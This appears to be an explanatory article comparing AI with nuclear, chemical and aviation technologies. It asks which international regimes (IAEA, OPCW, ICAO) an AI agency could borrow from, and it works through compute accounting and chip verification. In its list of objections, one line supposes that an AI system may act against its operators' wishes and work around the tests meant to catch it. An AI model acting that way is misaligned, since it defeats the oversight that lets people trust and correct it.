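# Structural disanalogies between AI and nuclear, chemical and aviation technologies

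## Which precedents would an international AI agency borrow from?

A structural disanalogy is a lasting difference between two technologies that may stop a rule made for one from working for the other. Such differences matter to proposals for an international artificial intelligence (AI) agency, most of which start from an existing body. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants; and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel. Proposals also cite the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), mostly as a warning, because it bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. Critics argue that AI differs from uranium, nerve agents and airliners in ways that would stop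 these models from working for AI.

### Four existing regimes

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" initiative and opened in Vienna in 1957. About 180 states belong to it. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and verifies that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them, made under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Some 190 states have joined that treaty; India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make, so each state keeps accounts of what it holds and the IAEA checks them with seals, cameras, samples and visits. The agency has tightened these safeguards over the decades. States must accept them, and through states so must the firms that run reactors and fuel plants. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the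 United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals outside the system and open only the civilian sites they choose. The two leading AI powers are both in that group, so an agency copied too closely from the IAEA would exempt the states that matter most to it.

Much of the IAEA's work has little to do with bombs. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson point to its help with medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, and to its own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. They attribute its success to a secretariat independent enough to contradict powerful members. In 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the UN Security Council that IAEA inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

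The OPCW has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has 193 member states, since 1997. It monitors toxic chemicals and their ingredients, which the convention sorts into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much civilian use they have. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, is on the strictest list, while phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics, is on the least strict. OPCW inspectors oversaw the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, which was completed in 2023, and they still visit ordinary commercial plants. Each member must pass laws that extend the ban to its own companies and citizens. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes as possible within 12 hours of notification. No state used that power in the convention's first 25 years.

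The IAEA and the OPCW cannot punish violations themselves. They report to their members and to the Security Council, and states decide how to respond. Wasil describes how this worked with Iran and Syria. After the IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations, sanctions pushed Iran into the 2015 nuclear deal, under which it accepted extensive inspections, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights over chemical weapons, but Russia, which holds a veto in the Security Council, protected Syria from harsher measures. An AI agency built on the same pattern would also depend on states to act on its findings, however good its inspections were.

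ICAO works quite differently. States founded it under the Chicago Convention of 1944, and 193 now belong. It deals with an activity, international civil flight, and does not cover military aircraft. Its council adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness and air traffic control, and states must notify ICAO where they depart from them. ICAO audits the national authorities that inspect aircraft and airlines, and publishes how well each state oversees its own industry. The pressure to comply comes mostly from other states, which can close their airports to airlines from a country with poor oversight.

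The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and now has nearly 190 member states. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types, or in quantities, that have no peaceful justification, so the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Members must also stop anyone on their territory from doing the same. A handful of staff in Geneva collect yearly declarations from members, though many do not send them. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, but the treaty has no inspectorate because negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001.

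### How companies build and run a frontier model

The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google begin by buying or renting AI chips, specialised processors that do simple arithmetic in parallel at great speed, and linking tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres. Computing power is very concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

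The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called model weights. These start random. During pretraining, the network receives fragments of text, code and other data and predicts what comes next. After each batch, the training software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this until the model predicts well, then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where it receives a numerical reward for success. This later training turns the text predictor into an assistant, or an agent that can operate a computer by itself.

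Engineers measure the computing power used in AI, known as compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A leading AI chip of 2022 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take one chip more than 3,000 years, or 30,000 chips about 39 days at full capacity. Real runs take longer because they waste some of that capacity. Frontier training therefore happens at large sites that use a great deal of electricity, which an outsider has some chance of noticing.

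Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run a copy of the model on far less hardware than training required, sometimes a single server. Most leading American developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor customers, refuse requests and withdraw a model that causes problems. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download, and they cannot recall the downloaded copies.

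An agency could try to control the chips, the training run, the weights or the service that customers use, and the choice largely determines which precedent looks relevant. Wasil notes that some proposals would have inspectors track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium, while testing a finished model before release is closer to certifying an aircraft.

### Who has proposed an agency

The nuclear comparison entered mainstream debate in 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human experts, would probably need something like an IAEA to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or compute. The same month, The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, called for an international AI safety body, and their chair at the time, former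 Irish president Mary Robinson, compared the moment with the start of the nuclear age in 1945. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of an agency inspired by the IAEA.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, favours a "CERN for AI" for the last years before AI matches human abilities across the board. The precedent is the physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund together. Wasil argues that a joint laboratory would still require inspection, because it reduces racing only if states forbid the same research elsewhere, and they would then need some way to catch secret projects.

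By 2026 the proposals had diverged. In July Altman called for a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others, a looser arrangement than the one he had endorsed three years earlier. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, objected that his plan left out the UN. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China. Despite its name, the proposed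 agency is closer to ICAO than to the IAEA's safeguards, because it would depend on common standards and national capacity and have no inspectors looking for hidden violations.

Robinson returned to the subject in September with Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

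### Where talks stand at the end of 2026

Of the several diplomatic tracks, the UN's is the most inclusive. In July all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they had a preliminary report from a 40-member scientific panel. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This split matters for any agency, since the IAEA offers technical help as well as inspection. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres, its most prominent advocate, is also leaving office, a change that Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United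 Nations and the Future of AI*, regard as critical for AI governance.

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish it, and Shanghai is its likely seat. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

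The clearest official support for an agency came that same week. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers from 20 states and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification (checking that other parties keep an agreement) and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

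At a summit in late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, as both the White House and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Days later in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

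Most recently, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is prioritising this agreement over a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact as announced contains no inspectorate, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan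 needs the support of the United States and China. None of these tracks has yet produced a binding limit on frontier models or inspectors to check compliance.

### The eight objections

Scepticism about the nuclear model is as old as the proposals. Backovsky and Bryson, who defend the comparison, name Bill Drexel, Michael Depp and Ian J. Stewart among the specialists who advised against leaning on it heavily. The main objections to borrowing from the nuclear, chemical and aviation regimes are these:

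- Nuclear inspectors count a scarce material that every bomb needs, and AI may have nothing comparable to count.
- A trained model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can make more copies at almost no cost.
- Private companies build frontier AI, but treaties bind states.
- The same chips and models are dual-use, serving hospitals and armies alike, so an inspector may not be able to tell a civilian project from a military one.
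- Models change within months, while governments take years to negotiate a treaty and often longer to amend it.
- Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do before states agreed to control them, whereas experts still disagree about whether and how AI would cause a catastrophe.
- Uranium has no aims, but an AI system may act against its operators' wishes and even work around the tests meant to catch it.
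- If whoever builds the most advanced system first could dominate everyone else, each party has a strong reason to cheat on any agreement to hold back.

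## When does a difference between technologies defeat a borrowed rule?

Each of the eight objections names a difference between AI and an older technology, but a difference alone does not show that a rule will fail. Uranium and nerve agents have little in common, yet the IAEA and the OPCW both require states to declare what they hold and send inspectors to check. ICAO also audits its members, though aviation differs from both. A borrowed rule fails only if it depended on something that the new technology lacks. Much of the debate instead concerns the broader question of whether AI resembles nuclear technology at all.

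### The critics' case

In June 2023, the arms-control researchers Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis made an early argument against applying nuclear rules to AI in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Every nuclear bomb needs special materials, they argue, so controlling access to those materials stops countries that are not allowed to have the weapon. AI is mostly software, it has uses throughout society, and developers increasingly design it for mass use. They conclude that containing it would be difficult or impossible, especially as open-source models spread, and that IAEA-style safeguards would not work.

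Afina and Lewis also make a political argument. Fear of nuclear war drove governments to create the IAEA and the NPT, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that the fear was justified. In 2023, Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI, and they worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from documented harms to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. This argument is separate from the technical one, because governments might not want inspections even if they were feasible, or might want inspections that were not feasible.

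Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, makes a political objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only after they agree that a threat is real and on what it is. His objection depends on opinion at a particular time, so new evidence could weaken it, unlike an objection based on the physics of uranium.

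Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, made the fullest version of the case two years later in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They see three basic differences. First, AI is far more general. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the atom's most important geopolitical use is the bomb, while most uses of AI will probably be commercial. Second, AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its holders can deny to everyone else. Third, getting even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this last point by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

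They argue from these differences that the non-proliferation regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. This description fits the regime's supply restrictions, but it fits the IAEA's accounting less well, because inspectors spend much of their time checking material that states hold legally. Accounting requires that the material be necessary and measurable, but it can work even when many countries have it. If the cartel argument is right, it therefore counts more heavily against export controls than against inspection.

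The dispute revived in September 2026, when Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and his colleague Christopher LaRoche published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the trouble with the nuclear-AI analogy. They argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes this line and develops it. A president who orders a nuclear launch could kill millions within half an hour. A chief executive who releases a model may also contribute to great harm, but the harm comes later, when other people misuse the model. If applied to AI, a rule about who may authorise a launch would therefore cover only the decision to release the model.

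Rebecca Gibbons, who studies the politics of non-proliferation, still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility, whether a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. She objects more strongly to the language of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

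The critics also borrow from older regimes. Afina and Lewis suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they recommend an agency inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the scientific evidence for governments, and they like how the International Telecommunication Union regularly revises its radio rules. Horowitz and Kahn also cite the FDA and the telecommunication union, and add ICAO and the UN treaty on the law of the sea. Since an AI model is not much like a drug, an airliner or an ocean, these critics evidently accept that rules can be borrowed from dissimilar technologies. They doubt that counting and containment can be borrowed for AI.

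### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

The most systematic survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, engaged properly with a nuclear case, and made recommendations for AI. These criteria favour writers who found something to learn from the nuclear record, so the collection is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it cannot show how many experts reject it.

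Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Toby Ord, for example, shows that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time at the end.
- **International security and strategy.** Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with one of a race for patents, and found that spending on safety can sometimes raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
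- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model here, and also a frequent target of criticism.
- **Safety regulation within countries.** These works study how governments license and audit nuclear plants, how the law assigns liability for accidents, and how operators report incidents.

Much the same differences appear in the literature on all four areas. AI is intangible software, it advances unusually fast, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Governments also lack the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that they had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

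Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be valuable despite these differences, because researchers use it for several purposes that do not require the technologies to be alike. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, for describing exactly how rivalry over AI departs from the Cold War. The nuclear record also contains warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues, for instance, say a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed because the Soviets believed it would lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject AI proposals that do the same. Finally, the history makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since statesmen and scientists in the 1940s seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

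This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is worthless. It gives less help to someone who wants to copy a particular mechanism, such as an inspectorate, and Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would need a much closer similarity. But the technologies probably don't need to be similar in general for a rule to transfer. Her survey found considerable optimism in the works on domestic safety, and the rules they study suggest a reason. A law that makes a plant's operator liable for accidents, or requires the operator to report near-misses, depends on there being an identifiable operator, not on uranium being scarce. An AI model that a company runs on its own servers has such an operator, but an open-weight model that thousands of strangers have downloaded does not. The same rule could therefore work for one way of releasing AI and fail for another.

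### A test by function

Asking what a borrowed rule is meant to do is more useful than asking whether AI resembles nuclear technology. Specialists in nuclear policy have been moving towards this view. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gathered more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), notes that participants doubted anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The report warns against expecting a single historical analogy to supply the right institution, and advises readers to "specify the function, specify the system, specify the human role" before judging risks. This advice chiefly concerns the use of AI in nuclear forces, but it applies equally to choosing an institutional model.

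Writers on AI often conflate functions that nuclear specialists keep separate. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes IAEA safeguards from the verification of arms-control treaties. Safeguards operate inside a state and are meant to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from civilian use. Arms-control verification operates between states that have agreed to a mutual limit, for example on the number or type of their weapons. It can be extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests. An objection that rules out safeguards for AI may not rule out remote monitoring.

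The sections that follow therefore apply the same test to each objection:

1. Name the function that an AI agency would borrow: counting, inspecting, certifying, setting standards or punishing.
2. Find the feature of the older technology, or of its industry, that the function relied on.
3. Ask whether AI lacks that feature and, if it does, whether something else could do the same job.

A difference defeats the borrowed rule only if AI lacks the feature and has no substitute for it.

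The features a rule depends on vary with its function. Counting nuclear material works because every bomb needs an input that inspectors can measure. Inspection requires the activity to happen in places inspectors can reach and to leave evidence there. Aircraft certification relies on a design that stays fixed after approval and on tests that predict how the aircraft will behave in service. ICAO's standards rely on the threat of being shut out of airports, and an AI standard-setter would need a comparable source of pressure, perhaps control over access to customers.

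Punishment is the function that depends least on technology. The IAEA and the OPCW leave it to states, and the cases of Iran and Syria depended on American policy and a Russian veto, respectively. AI's peculiarities could still weaken punishment indirectly, by making a violation harder to prove or to trace to a government. But even a serious obstacle is not a structural disanalogy if the nuclear and chemical regimes also faced it. Panda and McKeon think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, despite real technical limits, and they expect the same of AI. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) go further and argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

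### An example: environmental sampling

The IAEA's use of sampling shows how the test works. Inspectors take samples at a site, and laboratories examine them for traces of nuclear material. Afina and Lewis explain that weapons materials have unique signatures, and that routine inspections can pick up the tiniest traces and expose secret activity. The function of sampling is to find out what a state has not declared. It relies on a physical feature of nuclear work, which sheds particles that are hard to remove completely and that reveal what kind of work took place.

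AI chips lack this feature. They are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, as Sastry and colleagues point out in one of the works that Hatz reviewed. Training a dangerous model also leaves no residue on a chip that would distinguish it from one used to render a film. Swabbing a data centre would not reveal what its owners had computed, so the technique itself cannot transfer.

Whether the function of environmental sampling can transfer to AI depends on the substitutes, and AI has some for locating a site but much weaker ones for establishing what people did there. Environmental sampling does both with evidence that the suspect cannot easily falsify. To find a large undeclared AI site, an agency could look for its electricity use, cooling equipment, construction work or chip purchases. None of these is as distinctive as a particle of enriched uranium, since ordinary data centres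 also use power and buy chips, but inspectors could use them together to decide where to look. To learn what happened inside, inspectors would need records from the chips, the operator or its staff, and the people under suspicion may control all of these.

A substitute for sampling should be compared with how well the nuclear tools really performed. It would not have to be perfect to match these tools, which governments already rely on. After the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test. Even so, as Panda recalls in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, analysts disagreed about whether the particles came from a weapon or from some other man-made incident, and President Truman apparently went on doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Afina and Lewis rate the IAEA's safeguards as extraordinarily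 successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

### Arguing from a single case

The second step of the test, finding the feature on which a rule relied, is the least certain because it requires a claim about causes, and the nuclear age happened only once. Hatz notes that several of the writers she reviewed acknowledge this. Ord observes that history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from a single case and about biases in the surviving record.

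The slow spread of nuclear weapons is hard to attribute to any one cause. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda lists several structures that made nuclear weapons easier to live with, including deterrence, the non-proliferation regime, international checks on fissile material, American alliances and negotiated arms control. They operated together and reinforced one another, so nobody can test whether the rest would have held without one of them. If alliances were the main reason for the slow spread, because protected countries felt less need for their own bomb, then the lack of an AI equivalent to uranium matters less than the critics suppose, and the lack of an equivalent security guarantee matters more. Panda adds that specialists still dispute the basic lessons of the nuclear age, including how deterrence works and whether states can control escalation once a conflict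 has begun.

This uncertainty affects some parts of the test more than others. We know from physics that plutonium leaves traces, and engineers can investigate what evidence a data centre leaves without consulting history. Claims about why states joined a treaty or tolerated inspectors are much less certain. Comparing several regimes helps a little. The OPCW inspects commercial plants that handle phosgene, so a regime can evidently inspect something that is neither rare nor purely military. Some of the works in Hatz's review make such comparisons across aviation, biotechnology and other fields, but there are few comparable regimes, and each depended on the politics of its time.

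## Does AI have anything scarce that inspectors could count?

Critics of the nuclear model most often object that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, something scarce that inspectors could count. Nuclear inspectors use a counting method called material accountancy, which works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. Whether AI chips could take the place of plutonium depends on the details of that method.

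### How nuclear accountancy works

Nuclear safeguards start from an estimate of how much material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, but bomb-makers lose some material during manufacture. For uranium, the amount depends on how enriched it is. Enrichment, usually done in centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, above the roughly 0.7% found in natural uranium.

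The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming that it already has the necessary plants and has tested the other components:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
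| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors check nuclear material more often when a state could turn it into a weapon more quickly. They want to detect a diversion before the state could finish a weapon, so by long-standing practice they check separated plutonium about once a month and low-enriched uranium about once a year.

At a typical plant, accountancy goes through these steps:

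1. The state describes the plant's design to the IAEA, ideally before any nuclear material arrives. The IAEA divides the plant into areas and chooses the points at which to measure what passes between them.
2. The operator records every delivery and shipment, and periodically counts and measures everything in each area. The IAEA receives an itemised list.
3. Accountants add the deliveries to the opening stock and subtract the shipments. A plant that opened with 500 kg of plutonium, received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg should hold 550 kg. If it can find only 540 kg, more than one significant quantity is missing.
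4. Inspectors check a sample of the operator's figures by counting containers, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending some material to a laboratory.
5. Inspectors put seals on the containers they have checked and install cameras. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they need not measure the contents again.

Inspectors can keep account of the materials that every nuclear bomb needs because whatever leaves one tank must turn up somewhere else. These materials also emit radiation, so inspectors can confirm that a container holds what the operator declared.

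Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods one by one, but large plants also handle powders and liquids, which can only be measured approximately. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg a year, enough for ten bombs.

The accounts also cover only what a state declares. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA's layered system with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. But checking records at declared sites could not have exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group made public in 2002. The IAEA therefore asks whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, applies the same distinction to AI.

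### The case for counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early statement of the comparison, with an appendix on compute and uranium. Mills and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material. In the same way, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a harmless or a dangerous model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both can be monitored. The paper suggests tracking chips from the factory to the data centre with unique identifiers and tamper-proofing, and sketches an international chip registry.

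Its central argument is that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to supply. Large training runs are hard to hide, computing power is easy to quantify, and very few companies can make the chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate nuclear exports, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier.

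Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear framework but agree that chip production is concentrated. They write in AI Frontiers that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Miles Brundage, who worked on the Sastry paper while at OpenAI, concludes that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers (Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*). The comparison is a little loose, because it compares companies with states, and many more than nine states have nuclear material. But inspectors stationed at a few chip factories would see most of the world's supply of advanced chips where it is made.

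In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests. If that relationship holds, a developer's chips are a fair guide to what it could build.

One advantage of chips over uranium is that each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so inspectors can count them without the kind of measurement error that occurs at a large plutonium plant.

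### How many chips does a training run need?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^27 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that the largest known run at the time, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half that many.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips, so assume that it achieves 35% of that. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, and the chip's total is:

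10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^27 by this figure gives about 330,000 chips.

At 30,000 dollars each, the chips alone would cost around 10 billion dollars. Their electricity use would also be conspicuous. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Together they drew over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100. A data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the run would need around 440 megawatts. That is enough for some 350,000 American homes, and the site would have to remove nearly all of it as heat.

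An outsider would probably notice a site of this size, but it would not look unusual. The Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A fifth of that fleet could have done the forbidden run.

The run would have taken just over 2% of the world's stock at the start of the year. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI's ranges for sales of individual chips typically span a factor of two, and a developer that trains in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, as major laboratories now often do, would need only about half as many H100s. Even so, a significant quantity of chips would be large. A state would find 330,000 chips, with their power supply and cooling, much harder to hide than 8 kg of plutonium, which fits in a small box.

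The timing is also reasonably favourable. A hundred-day training run lasts about as long as a state might need to extract plutonium from used fuel and shape it, so monthly inspections could catch the run before it finished. Brundage is less confident. He accepts that some dangerous activities may take months, but thinks others, such as disabling a safety feature, might take hours or even seconds. Counting chips would not help with these.

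### Where chips differ from uranium

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips do the processing, so a chip's nearest nuclear counterpart is a centrifuge rather than uranium, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. Inspectors can check whether the weight of the uranium passing through a plant adds up. Chips stay where they are, and a forbidden training run neither uses them up nor changes them, so an inspector who found every chip in its place would learn nothing about what the operator had computed.

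The nearest thing to a material balance would be an account of chip time. A site with 330,000 chips has about 8 million chip-hours a day, and its operator could declare how it spent them. Inspectors would check that the declared jobs added up to the hours available and that each job was what the operator claimed. They would need records that the operator could not falsify.

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can also test the product. Yonadav Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that the same types of centrifuge make uranium for power stations and for bombs, depending on how long they run and how the operator arranges them. Inspectors can tell the results apart by measuring enrichment. For AI they would have to test the model, and no single number separates a safe model from a dangerous one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an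 inspector can measure isotopes without being as capable as the people under inspection, but verifying what an AI system can do requires comparable ability.

AI training has no fixed minimum number of chips either. A developer with 33,000 chips could do the same run in 1,000 days, although a better model would probably have overtaken the result by then. Physics sets the minimum amount of material for a bomb, and that amount changes little, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues accept that this will erode controls on compute and recommend reviewing them at least once a year. They also warn that anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training.

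AI chips are not radioactive, and Sastry and colleagues point out that a capable model also has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's intentions are harder to infer. The chips mostly do ordinary work, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. An agency would therefore have to keep accounts for many ordinary businesses or exempt smaller sites. Brundage thinks that tracking the ten largest data centres may be very feasible, but that tracking the top hundred, let alone the top thousand, would be much harder.

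The supply is also growing fast. Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for six of the runs in the example.

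Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it has kept growing at that rate, it is now around 36 million H100-equivalents, and the forbidden run would need less than 1% of it. A registry that lost track of 1% of the world's chips could therefore miss enough for a whole run, much as a 1% measurement error at a large plutonium plant could hide enough plutonium for several bombs. Serial numbers remove the measurement error, but records could still be false or missing.

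Rapid growth does help an agency in one respect. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before the agency began counting would make up only about 15% of the total two years later. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a gap in old production records continues to matter. But old chips can still train any model they could train when new, so the uncounted chips would be harmless only if the danger came solely from the newest and largest models.

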